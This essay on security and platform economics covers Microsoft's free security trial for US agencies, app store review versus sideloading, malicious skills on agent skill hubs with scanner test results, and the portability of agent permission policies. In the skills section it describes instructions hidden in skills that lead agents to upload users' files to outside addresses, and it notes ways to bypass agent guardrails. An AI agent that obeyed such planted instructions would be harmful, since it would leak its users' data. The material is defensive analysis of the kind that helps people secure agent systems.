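Microsoft had tried a different way of spreading its better security tools two years before the email theft. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers had stolen data from US agencies, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product that a Microsoft engineer had warned about. When President Biden asked technology companies for help in August 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

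ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated a Microsoft plan known inside the company as the White House Offer. Its reporting drew on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous. Microsoft offered federal agencies the G5 licence's security features free for up to a year, and would send consultants to install them. The G5's list price was nearly 60 per cent higher than that of the G3, the licence many agencies already had.

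The administration had wanted the advanced tools included in the government's existing licences, with the safest settings on by default. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently, so it offered them free for a limited time.

Microsoft sent consultants because fewer agencies than it expected had accepted an earlier giveaway, a year of its advanced logs offered after the SolarWinds attack. Even free software has to be installed and staff trained to use it, so the consultants did that work and made the tools part of employees' daily routines. Former salespeople said they expected few agencies to undo that work when the free year ended. A senior manager asked staff to forecast which customers would go on to pay.

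Microsoft also hoped to sell more computing power. After the upgrade, agencies might adopt other products that ran on Azure, which charges by use, and salespeople expected the offer to help Microsoft win business from AWS.

Salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping rivals' security products, which they called "redundant" once an agency had the G5. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said that one upgrade could displace half a dozen or more suppliers. Sondhi now works for Trellix, a competitor that says it lost federal business after the offer, so he has an interest in this account. But the advice would have made sense to an agency paying twice for the same protection.

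According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer later paid for the G5, and so did many civilian agencies. Microsoft denies trapping these customers. It told ProPublica that its only aim was to meet an urgent government request, that nothing guaranteed a purchase, and that agencies "were free to engage with other vendors". It said customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors and needed the upgrade to meet its security goals.

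The renewals fit both accounts, since an agency might keep the G5 because it liked the product or because leaving would cost too much. Suppose the old licence costs 100 per employee a year, the new one 160, and rivals' security products 45. Before the trial, the agency would save 15 a year by keeping its old licence and the rivals' products. If going back after the trial costs 50 per employee, three years of savings come to only 45, so staying is cheaper over that period. The agency may then renew an upgrade it would not have bought without the trial.

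Several lawyers told ProPublica that the offer let Microsoft avoid the competitive bidding that federal agencies normally require. One thought the offer might have broken the rule against gifts from contractors, but knew of no earlier case that applied the rule this way. Microsoft said written agreements covered the free consulting and that it had treated the free upgrades as a discount on existing contracts.

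### Who stays protected

The offer probably improved security at agencies that accepted it. The G5 licence included the log that later revealed Storm-0558, and consultants helped agencies use features they might otherwise have ignored. But the offer left gaps across the government. The Commerce Department had no G5 licences when Storm-0558 entered its mailboxes in June 2023, nearly two years after Microsoft's pledge. If Microsoft had instead added the log to every existing licence in 2021, as the administration wanted, Commerce could have reviewed what the attackers did.

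A permanent free default protects customers that do nothing, while a paid tier protects only those that buy it. A trial temporarily protects everyone who accepts it, then only those who pay. Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers, of whom 90 would set up a protection themselves. A free default that 1 per cent refuse protects 990. If half the customers accept a trial and four-fifths of those later pay, the trial protects 500 in the first year and 400 afterwards. That is far more than the 90 who would have acted on their own, but it leaves 600 without the protection.

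The customers that do not pay may also be the ones that most need help. In June 2024, Microsoft made a similar offer to rural American hospitals, giving them a free year of advanced security. A hospital with little money gets real protection during that year but may have to give it up when the free period ends, and the patients whose records it holds have no say in that decision.

A permanent free default also has drawbacks. It takes sales from rivals and may raise prices for all customers, because the vendor has to recover its expenses. These drawbacks are smallest when the default covers a basic protection that nearly every customer needs and leaves room for others to sell something better.

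### Agent controls sold in more expensive licences

The same choice arises when a platform sells guardrails for agents as an extra. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, is a paid product, so a company that runs agents without it does not get its controls. Whether this makes agents less safe overall depends partly on which guardrails customers have to pay for.

Logs are a poor choice for a paid extra because customers cannot buy records of an attack after it has happened. A retailer that discovers fraudulent refunds can buy a filter that day and block the next attack. But if it has no record of earlier tool calls, buying logging then will not show which refunds the agent paid last month or whose instructions it followed. Other companies may also need that record if the same attacker has hijacked their agents, just as 21 organisations benefited from the State Department's log.

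The Review Board's standard would be a reasonable minimum for agents. Under it, the platform would record every tool call and every access to the customer's data, and keep the records for six months at no extra charge. AWS's usage-based charges are easier for a small customer to afford than an expensive licence, but they still give customers a reason to record less.

Platforms could still charge for analysing the records. The Board accepted that many customers would need additional tools for this, including some from other companies. The State Department built Big Yellow Taxi itself, using Microsoft's log. Outside products can already read AgentCore's records, so making those records free could create more work for independent security firms.

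Vendors can also improve some default settings without adding a product. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Azure's AI services create permanent access keys by default, and that 97 per cent of the organisations using them leave this setting unchanged. An attacker who steals such a key can keep using the service until someone cancels it. Azure already supports temporary credentials, which would limit the damage. Customers are as likely to keep an unsafe default as a safe one, so selling better protection in a higher licence tier would do little for organisations that have never looked at their keys.

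Customers considering trials of agent products face the same questions that federal agencies faced in 2021. ProPublica draws this comparison with the US government's recent AI agreements, which let agencies use ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Those agreements cover general AI tools. A free year of a permission gateway would create a more serious problem, because by the end of the year the customer may have written hundreds of rules for it and cancelled its previous supplier. A customer that then declined to pay would have to stop its agents or run them without those rules. Customers can judge such an offer properly only if they know the later price at the start and can take their rules elsewhere.

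## App store review as security supplied by the gatekeeper

Windows users can install almost any program, but Apple decides which apps can run on an iPhone. In most of the world, the only ordinary way to get an iPhone app is through Apple's App Store, and Apple reviews every app before listing it. Apple defends this arrangement as a security measure. Google's Android phones also have a reviewed store, Google Play, but they accept apps from elsewhere too, a practice known as sideloading. Phones are therefore a good test of whether safety requires a platform's owner to control what runs on it.

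### Six controls, and which of them need a single store

Before submitting an app, a developer must register with Apple, which ties the app to a person or company that Apple can ban. In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 registrations and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). After submission, software scans the app for known malware, and then a human reviewer checks that the app does what its description promises and that the access it requests makes sense for its purpose. A noughts-and-crosses game that requests access to the camera or health data may fail this review.

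An approved app carries a cryptographic signature, which lets the phone block software from unknown sources. Once the app is running, a sandbox stops it from accessing other apps' data and requires the user's permission before it can open photos or contacts. If the app later proves harmful, Apple can remove it and close the developer's account.

| Control | What it does | Can it work with several stores? |
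|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Ties an app to someone the platform can ban | Yes |
| Automated scan | Finds known malware | Yes; it can also run on the phone |
| Human review | Catches apps that misrepresent their purpose | Yes, if the phone refuses unreviewed apps |
| Code signing | Shows who made an app and blocks unknown code | Yes |
| Sandbox | Limits what a running app can reach | Yes |
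| Removal | Stops a harmful app from spreading | Mostly; the platform can cancel a signature, but each store controls its own listings |

A single store makes it easy to ensure that every app goes through human review. The phone could also enforce this by blocking any app that Apple has not reviewed and signed, wherever the user found it. Apple could therefore keep its power to veto apps without being their only distributor.

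### What Apple and Google count

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23 per cent), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Most of these rejections had little to do with security. About 65 per cent cited performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, and only 7 per cent (151,159) cited safety rules. The safety total is an unreliable count of dangerous apps, because the safety rules also cover pornography and the total is too small to include most of the 443,000 rejections for privacy violations. Apple later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions.

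In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were later changed to commit fraud. The store held about 2.2 million apps. Reviewers cannot catch changes made after approval, so this kind of fraud calls for continued monitoring and removal.

Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps from Google Play in 2025 for breaking its policies, and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. A rejection total can rise because reviewers have become stricter or because attackers have submitted more apps. Neither Google's total nor Apple's measures how many harmful apps got through review or how many people they hurt. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* reports that no outside auditor has verified either company's fraud statistics and that the companies use different methods.

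### Malware inside and outside Google's store

In 2018 Google found harmful apps on 0.08 per cent of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. In August 2025 it reported over 50 times as much malware from internet sideloading as on Google Play (Google, 2025). By March 2026 Google was giving the multiple for sideloaded sources as "over 90 times" (*Android developer verification*, 2026).

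These multiples do not show that sideloading became ten times as dangerous. The 2018 comparison counted devices, but the announcements of the later ones did not specify whether Google had counted apps, installations or devices. The unit matters because an attacker can produce thousands of slightly different copies of one malicious app. The same uncertainty affects Google's count of new malicious apps found outside its store, which the German technology site Heise gives as 5 million in 2023, 13 million in 2024 and 27 million in 2025.

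As with antivirus, part of the gap may come from differences between users. People who sideload may be looking for pirated games, and scammers send victims to outside sources partly because Google Play would block their apps. Google reports that over 95 per cent of installations of major financial-fraud malware families came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers. If Google closed that route, some scammers would try harder to get into the store.

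Independent researchers have also found that Google Play is safer per installation but still accounts for much of the harm. NortonLifeLock, a security company, and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid studied 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. According to NDTV, 67.2 per cent of malicious installations came from Google Play and 10.4 per cent from other app stores. The researchers attributed Google Play's large share to its huge volume of installations and concluded that its defences mostly work. For example, if 900 of every 1,000 installations come from a store where 1 per cent are harmful, and the other 100 come from places where 5 per cent are, the store delivers nine harmful apps and the other places deliver five.

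Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) argues that Google should worry more about malware in its own store. The article cites the security firm Zscaler, which found 239 malicious apps on Google Play with 42 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025. HUMAN Security's Satori Threat Intelligence team found that attackers had used 224 apps, with 38 million downloads, for advertising fraud. Both companies have an interest in publicising threats, and a download does not always harm a user, but all these apps had passed Google's checks.

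### The findings in Epic v. Apple

An American court examined Apple's security claims in 2021, after Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued for the right to open its own store on the iPhone. Epic's expert, computer scientist James Mickens, testified that the operating system provides the essential security. He argued that a sandbox restricts a malicious app however it reached the device, Courthouse News reported.

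Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, replied that attackers can trick people into giving permission. A fake dating app can ask for access to a user's photos, which seems reasonable, and then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The sandbox allows this because the user agreed to it. A human reviewer might notice that the app isn't really a dating app.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted much of Apple's argument. She found that distributing apps through one store improved security, mainly by stopping tricks of this kind, and that unrestricted sideloading would increase infections. She also accepted that review was imperfect. Apple's former head of app review had put its error rate at around 15 per cent in 2015, though the trial did not establish how many of those errors were approvals of harmful apps and how many were rejections of good ones.

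But she also found that Apple could review apps without being the only company to distribute them. Apple could return an approved app to the developer, who could sell it directly or through another store. Apple could also inspect and certify whole stores, much as it already certified companies that distribute apps to their own employees. Another option was notarisation, which Apple uses on Macs. Apple scans an app with automatic tools and marks it as safe, and users see a warning before opening an app without that mark. Apple could add human review to this process.

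Apple objected that Macs had more malware than iPhones, and Federighi testified that 110 pieces had got past notarisation in 2020. However, Apple collected malware data only on Macs, so he had no comparable figure for the iPhone, and the judge gave this testimony little weight. Apple still won on most of Epic's claims, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

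### Notarisation in Europe

In 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple can still reject apps there because every iPhone app must pass notarisation, which Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes as a baseline review for security and privacy. This review applies a subset of the App Store's rules, according to Apple's *Submit for Notarization*.

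The European check is stricter than the one on Macs. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) explains that software scans for malware, and then a person checks that the app works as advertised. The app may not download further executable code or read files outside its sandbox. Apple then encrypts and signs the app. The European check thus keeps human review, which Gonzalez Rogers considered the part most useful against deception.

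Apple still maintains that the law has made its customers less safe. Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* warns that the law opens new avenues for malware and fraud and leaves Apple less able to help users who have trouble with apps from other stores. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether malware on European iPhones increased. Trusted Future, an advocacy group critical of the law, complains that the European Commission's first review of the law did not assess its effects on security.

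Even a low infection rate would prove little so far, because attackers can reach few users through the new stores. One of these stores, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026. Its owner blamed complex business terms that did not suit the company (*Closing Setapp Mobile Marketplace*, 2026). As a rough comparison, the security firm Netcraft found malware in about 5 per cent of the iPhone apps it sampled from unofficial stores that predated the Act and misused Apple's developer tools (*What Apple Is Afraid of*). Those stores had no notarisation, so they show what an unchecked market can look like, not what the Act produced.

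Notarisation also lets Apple refuse software for reasons other than security. *Mini vMac for iOS Rejected via Notarization* (2024) describes how Apple refused a program that emulates an old Macintosh. One reader objected that Apple was supposed to act like a telephone company, which carries every call. FSFE (2025), a European free-software organisation, considers notarisation unlawful and contributed to a complaint by civil-society groups. In that complaint, ARTICLE 19 (2025) argues that Apple's control over distribution harms developers and users.

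### Google's identity checks

Google is moving in the opposite direction, from an open system towards more control. Under its new rules, developers must prove their identity and register their apps with Google, even if they never use Google Play. The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will extend to every source of apps over several months.

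Google doesn't review apps from outside its store the way it reviews those in it. Its identity check makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, but a scammer with a false identity or a newly created company might still pass. Registered apps already account for over 99 per cent of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or providing government identification.

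*Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that users can still install unregistered apps, but they must go through several steps and wait 24 hours. The wait could stop a scammer who keeps a victim on the phone and demands immediate action. It is too early to measure the effect on malware, because the first stage covers participating stores and, according to Google's own figures, most of the danger lies outside them.

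Google can also block dangerous apps without approving each one in advance. When someone tries to install an app from a browser or messaging service, the phone can stop the installation if the app asks for permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google blocked 266 million such attempts in 2025. Like default antivirus, this protects users who never change a setting, and it doesn't require all apps to come from one store.

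### Protection for users, power over rivals

The best argument for review by the platform is that most people cannot judge software. They can't read an app's code, and permission prompts leave them to make the decision that a scammer is trying to influence. Review also helps honest newcomers, because users who trust the store will try an app from a developer they don't know. Apple has its own reason to keep that trust, because in its internal surveys, 50 to 62 per cent of users in most countries considered security and privacy important when buying an iPhone.

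Apple's expert in the Epic case added that several stores are only as safe as the weakest one, since a scammer needs just one store to accept the app. Epic's expert replied that more stores would put more reviewers on the problem. Gonzalez Rogers found both effects plausible but had no evidence of which was larger. Some stores could also be stricter than Apple's, such as one run by Disney for children. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, argued similarly in the appeal that customers have different security needs and that Apple's rules prevent the market from serving them.

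The objection to Apple's role is that it also profits from the rules it enforces. Apple has charged many developers a 30 per cent commission, and the judge found no evidence that it had based this rate on the value of its services. She also found that Apple had invested little in the store's core features, employed only about 500 human reviewers, and been slow to adopt automated tools. Apple's rules kept Microsoft's and Nvidia's game-streaming apps off the iPhone, although both companies later reached iPhone users through the web.

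Apple's former head of app review described the review process as a weapon against competitors. The judge found little objective evidence for this, so the case does not show that Apple routinely used safety as a pretext. In 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying, in order to "maintain a valued revenue stream", as the Daily Journal reported. That dispute was about payments, not malware, but it gives more reason to doubt Apple's motives.

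Much of this objection would disappear if an outside body could hear appeals against Apple's safety decisions while Apple continued to review every app. In 2025 developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says most of the removed apps were fraudulent or illegal, which may well be true, but it publishes no independent judgement of the cases. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for open competition on the web, argues that gatekeepers should not be presumed to provide better security. It cites past failures such as XcodeGhost, malware that entered the App Store in 2015 through a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools.

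### Malicious skills for agents

Agents now have their own version of apps, called skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular task. Anyone can publish one on public registries called skill hubs. Skills have less protection around them than phone apps because an agent carries out a skill's instructions with its own privileges. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step steals the file without needing any malicious code, by telling the agent to upload it to an outside address for "validation".

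In February 2026, researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign that had spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the public hub for the OpenClaw agent. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub and found that attackers republished the same skill under new names and accounts. Identity checks like Google's would make this republishing harder.

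Counting malicious skills is harder than these totals suggest. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) audited 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent, as *SkillProbe* (2026) notes. But a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might exploit, and most vulnerable skills may have honest authors. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for deliberate attacks in registries without central vetting and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157, agreed that only 95 were malicious, and judged 34 harmless.

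Some hubs, including SkillsMP, which lists over four million skill files, run no scanner. Others scan skills, but malicious ones still get in. *MalSkills* (2026) found 400 malicious skills across seven registries, 262 of them in three registries that claimed to run security checks. Those three may have held more skills than the other four, so the count doesn't show that the checks made them worse.

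Yang and colleagues tested the scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table gives each scanner's best overall result. A hub that runs a scanner with a different language model may get a different result.

| Scanner | Hubs that use it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
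| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter, from an independent developer | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's own scanner did worst at finding attacks, and the scanner with the best overall score came from outside the hubs. Fixed rules do badly when an attacker writes instructions in ordinary language. On one set of such attacks, Cisco's scanner found 7.5 per cent with rules alone and 96.8 per cent with a language model added. At about $0.0004 per skill for the language model, ClawHub could scan the 85,130 skills in the researchers' collection for about $34, so expense can hardly explain why some hubs have no scanner.

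False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose a hub has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. Cisco's scanner would catch 95 of these but also block about 1,760 harmless skills, so only one warning in 20 would be real. With skill-vetter, about one in eight would be real. One harmless skill that scanners blocked was a telephone service that sent its access key back to the company that issued it, which is how signing in normally works. On ClawHub, NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8 per cent of skills. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

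*Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious ranges from 6 per cent at SkillsDirectory to 46.8 per cent at ClawHub. The gap may be due as much to differences between the scanners as to differences between the skills. A human reviewer could rule out many false alarms by checking whether a skill needs the access it uses, as Apple's reviewers do with apps.

A catalogue in which a vendor reviews every skill before listing it should therefore be safer than an open hub, but these studies examined only open registries, so they don't measure the difference. Experience with phone app stores suggests that some harmful skills would still pass review and that others would become harmful through changes made after approval. Such changes are harder to detect in tool servers, which connect agents to outside tools. A hub can detect changes to a skill's files by checking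 them against a recorded digital fingerprint, but a tool server may run on its owner's machines, where the owner can alter its behaviour without changing anything the reviewer saw.

So a customer that installs only reviewed skills still needs controls while the agent is running. A list of approved domains would stop the spreadsheet skill from sending its file to an unknown address, even if every scanner had missed the instruction. The agent's host can enforce that list without deciding which skills its customers may install.

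An agent platform that claimed such a veto would have Apple's conflict of interest, because it could reject a rival's permission gateway or logging tool as unsafe. The skill hubs already organise review differently, with NVIDIA, Tencent and Cisco supplying scanners for hubs they do not own. A platform could require every skill to carry a signed approval from a qualified reviewer and let customers choose which reviewers to trust.

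## What keeps customers in, and which agent policies can move

A customer that dislikes its platform's guardrails can look for better ones elsewhere, but moving involves switching costs, which are everything the customer must spend or risk to change vendors. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a customer with a vendor it would otherwise leave. On an agent platform, switching costs depend largely on how much of the customer's security work will still function on another platform.

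### The price of leaving

The lecture slides *Recognizing Lock-In* give a rule of thumb from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian that a vendor's profit from a locked-in customer equals the total switching cost plus the vendor's advantage in quality or cost. The total switching cost includes both the customer's costs and the new supplier's. In the slides' example, changing internet providers costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. A new provider that expects to earn $100 from the customer can cover both amounts and still gain, but one that expects $70 cannot, so the customer stays.

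Course notes from National Chiao Tung University (2006) express the rule in algebra. Suppose two vendors offer equally good platforms that each cost c a year to run. The current vendor charges p, moving costs s, and the interest rate is r. To win the customer, a rival must take s off its first year's price, after which it can charge p too. The rival breaks even when

(p − s − c) + (p − c)/r = 0, which is the same as (p − c) + (p − c)/r = s.

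The left side of the second equation is the present value of everything the current vendor earns by keeping the customer, so that profit equals s. If the vendor charged more, a rival could profitably lure the customer away.

A hypothetical retailer with 400 agent policies on one platform would spend $144,000 rewriting them for another, at three hours per policy and $120 an hour. Running both platforms during the move would cost $60,000, and new security audits would cost $96,000, for a total of $300,000. Over three years, ignoring interest, the retailer would gain by switching only if the new platform were worth over $100,000 a year more to it than the current one.

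"Worse" can mean a higher price or a gateway that lets through more fraudulent refunds. The retailer counts only its own losses. If it bears half the damage from hijacked agents, and suppliers and shoppers bear the rest, the gateway could cause $200,000 a year more harm than a rival's before the retailer had a reason to switch.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the customer plans. A retailer that looks only one year ahead would accept a one-year gap of $300,000. A retailer that expected to use the new platform indefinitely would accept a gap of only about $27,000 a year, at 10 per cent interest. Agent products change quickly, which may lead customers to plan less far ahead and so make them more likely to stay with their current platform.

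Lock-in also changes over time. According to the slides, it weakens as equipment ages but grows as staff learn a system and data builds up in it. Policies build up too, and if the retailer adds 100 a year, the cost of rewriting its policies rises by $36,000 a year.

Customers may get some of this money up front. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian writes that vendors compete hard for new customers because they can profit from them later. A platform that expects to earn $300,000 from a captive retailer could spend much of that on discounts or a free trial, as Microsoft did with federal agencies. Varian therefore doubts that switching costs always hurt buyers, though he cites the economist Paul Klemperer's conclusion that they generally do, by raising prices over a product's lifetime and discouraging new competitors. An early discount also does nothing for the shoppers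 and suppliers whom a weak guardrail later exposes, because it goes to the retailer.

### Four parts of a portable policy

Portability is the ability to move policies, identities, logs and records to another platform and have them work there. For a single policy, this has four requirements. The new platform must be able to read the policy's text. The policy must allow and forbid the same real actions as before. Something must block the actions it forbids. The customer also needs evidence that all this worked, for its own investigators and for auditors.

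The retailer's $300,000 can be divided the same way. The rewriting covers text and meaning, the parallel running mostly tests meaning and enforcement, and the audits produce evidence. If a translation program cut the rewriting from three hours per policy to half an hour, the retailer would save $120,000. It would still have to pay $180,000 to switch, enough to keep it with a vendor that was worse by $60,000 a year.

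### Moving the refund rule

The rule that limits an AgentCore agent to refunds below $500 makes a good test, because the retailer can choose a destination that uses the same language. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS for building agents, can run on other companies' servers and includes a component that checks Cedar rules before each tool call. Using the conventions in Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the retailer might rewrite the rule like this:

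```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.session has team &&
  context.session.team == "customer-service" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Every name outside the amount condition has changed. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule on AgentCore may refer only to AgentCore's own types of user, tool and gateway, and the platform generates the permitted names from the customer's list of tools. Strands uses a plain tool name and a generic user, so the original text cannot move to AgentCore unchanged.

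An outdated tool name can block permitted actions or allow forbidden ones. If the retailer copies a "permit" rule for refunds without changing the tool's name, the rule never matches and Strands blocks every refund, which staff will notice within minutes. But suppose the retailer also lets managers use every tool, with one "forbid" rule against refunds to accounts under fraud review. If that rule keeps the old tool name, it never matches either, and managers' agents can refund those accounts without anyone seeing an error. Strands can catch unknown names when the rules load if the developer supplies the list of tools to check against.

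Rules that apply to a specific gateway are also hard to move. On AgentCore, the retailer could limit refunds to $500 on its live gateway and $5,000 on a test gateway that moves no real money. Strands treats every tool call as acting on the same resource, so the rules would no longer distinguish between the gateways, and the test rule would let the live agent refund up to $5,000. The retailer would have to add a condition that names the environment.

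The amount can change its meaning too. If the old payment tool counts in cents, a $500 refund limit is written as 50,000. On a new tool that counts in dollars, the same number would allow refunds of almost $50,000. A program that checked only grammar and names would miss the error, because the text would be valid on both platforms.

Identity is harder to move than names. AgentCore takes the team name "customer-service" from a token signed by the retailer's identity provider, while Strands takes it from whatever the retailer's own software passes when it starts the agent. The rule remains as trustworthy only if that software checks the token's signature and copies the team name from the token. If the software accepts a team name from the user's request, anyone who types "customer-service" satisfies the condition. Even within AWS, the retailer would have to rewrite the rule for a gateway that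 uses AWS's own sign-in system, because callers there carry no team tag.

Strands also lets developers choose what happens if the code that supplies these facts fails. By default, the error stops the request. Developers can instead choose to refuse the tool call or let it proceed, in which case a failed identity lookup would let the call bypass the rule.

Because both systems use Cedar, a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permission on either one. Some other policy systems apply the first rule that matches, so a $200 refund to an account under fraud review would go through if the general permission came before the "forbid" rule in the file. A translator has to preserve this precedence as well as the individual rules.

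### Rules that depend on history

A cap on total refunds needs a temporal policy, which takes earlier calls into account. AWS customers write temporal policies in Dogwood, an extension of the Cedar language that AWS open-sourced in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood. Policies that use Dogwood's extra conditions are not valid in Cedar, so a customer can move them only to a platform that supports those conditions.

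AWS published a program for trying out the language but advises against using it to control live systems. A company that wanted to enforce Dogwood rules elsewhere would have to build an event log with trustworthy timestamps, authenticated entries and strict separation between customers. This log is the most demanding part, and the open licence covers only the rule. Rules with these conditions also can't use Cedar's mathematical analysis, which would help the retailer check a translation.

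The effect of a limit depends on whether the log counts requests or completed actions. Suppose the retailer caps refunds at $1,000 per session and the agent requests three refunds of $400 at the same moment. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third, but a rule that adds up completed refunds allows all three, for a total of $1,200, because none has finished yet. InfoQ describes AWS's own example of this problem, with bank transfers. Strands has a simpler counter that increases only after a successful call, so a customer that moved a request-based limit to Strands could weaken the limit even if the number stayed the same.

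An agent's history may also be missing when it moves to a new platform. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up in the past hour. With an empty log, that rule blocks a legitimate transfer until the agent repeats the lookup. A spending cap can allow overspending, because the empty log makes it appear that the agent has spent nothing. The retailer can avoid both problems by letting open sessions finish on the old platform and starting only new ones on the new platform.

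### Enforcement and evidence after the move

The same rule may also block fewer actions after a move. AWS enforces it at a gateway outside the agent, for all tool traffic that passes through, while Strands checks it inside the toolkit that runs the agent. Code that takes control of the agent's process might skip the Strands check or call the payment system directly, so the retailer would need to keep the payment password out of that process and put an independent gateway in front of the refund tool.

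Logs are easier to move out of AWS. 3h4x recommends exporting AgentCore's records through OpenTelemetry, so that the customer isn't bound to AWS's storage period or format. The customer keeps a readable history of refused refunds, but that history doesn't show that the new check refuses them, because the old entries record what a different enforcement point did.

The retailer can produce new evidence by replaying old requests. It could send 10,000 recorded refund requests to the new gateway, with the payment tool disconnected, and compare the decisions with the original ones. If all 10,000 match, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of similar requests would get a different decision. Attackers do not send typical requests, so the retailer should add difficult cases such as a refund of exactly $500, a missing team, a forged team, and several requests at once.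 Replay is one of the main reasons to take full records when moving, since a customer without them can test only the cases it thinks of.

### What the open standards cover

Several open standards help with parts of this work. Their scope is easiest to see next to what the customer must still arrange.

| Standard | What it helps to move | What it leaves to the customer or platform |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The text of permission rules and the way they combine | Names of tools, trusted facts about the caller, enforcement |
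| Open Policy Agent | Rules for many kinds of software, with an engine to evaluate them | Names, trusted facts, and how "allow" and "deny" combine |
| MCP | Tool descriptions and tool calls | The customer's permission rules |
| A2A | Messages between agents and descriptions of their abilities | An agent's reputation and the user's consent to move its memory |
| OpenTelemetry | The format of activity records | Proof that the records are complete and unaltered |
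| SPIFFE | The identity of a running program | Which user it serves and what it may do |

Cedar seems the most likely to preserve a rule's logical meaning when it moves between platforms. The Cedar project maintains a formal specification, tests its software against it, and offers versions for Go and Java programs. Two platforms that use Cedar should therefore reach the same decision when given the same rule and facts. AWS has handed the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a neutral host for open-source software, where it has entry-level "sandbox" status. InfoQ (2026) lists Cloudflare, MongoDB and StrongDM among the adopters.

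Open Policy Agent is a more mature CNCF project with a broader purpose. Companies use its language, Rego, to control servers and software releases as well as applications. This breadth gives policy authors more freedom, including over what happens when rules conflict, so a retailer translating from Cedar would have to write the "forbid wins" principle in Rego.

MCP makes tools portable. Its current version, dated 28 July 2026, requires each web request to name the tool in a header, so an independent gateway can recognise a refund request without reading its contents, though it still needs the amount to apply the $500 limit. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the new version also drops the opening exchange that set up a session. This makes it easier to spread traffic over many servers, but a rule about a session's total now needs a reliable session identifier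 from somewhere else.

Xie cites version 1.0.1 of A2A for messages between agents. It lets one agent discover another and send it a task, even if different companies host them. SPIFFE gives programs on different clouds a common form of identity, and 3h4x considers it the fallback for companies whose agents run both inside and outside AWS. Neither standard transfers a rule such as "this agent may grant refunds below $500" to a new platform.

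### XACML, an earlier common language

Companies have tried to standardise access rules before. In 2003 the standards body OASIS approved XACML, a language meant to let one set of rules govern software from many vendors. Like Cedar, it described who wanted to do what to which resource. It also separated the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it, a design that agent gateways still follow. Version 3.0 followed in 2013. Some governments, banks and other large organisations adopted XACML, but most application developers did not.

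One obstacle was that XACML rules were tedious to write. They used XML, a verbose format, and each comparison had to formally name its function and data type, so the refund limit could take dozens of lines. Developers also had to rebuild their applications to ask an outside service for permission, when a few lines of ordinary code would do the job for a single program.

The deeper obstacle was that rules written in the same language could mean different things at different companies. XACML could state that a caller's department must be "customer service", but each company chose its own department names and decided where the information came from. XACML also offered several ways to resolve conflicts between rules, so two valid rule sets containing the same rules could reach opposite decisions. A customer might therefore export a file that another product could read and still spend months making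 it work.

Cedar is much easier to read than XACML, and its single method of handling conflicts removes one source of error. Agents also give it a better starting point, because many tool calls already go through MCP, where a gateway can check them. But each customer still has to handle names, trusted facts and enforcement, as with XACML. A shared vocabulary for common actions such as refunds, deletions and outgoing emails would probably help more than another rule language.

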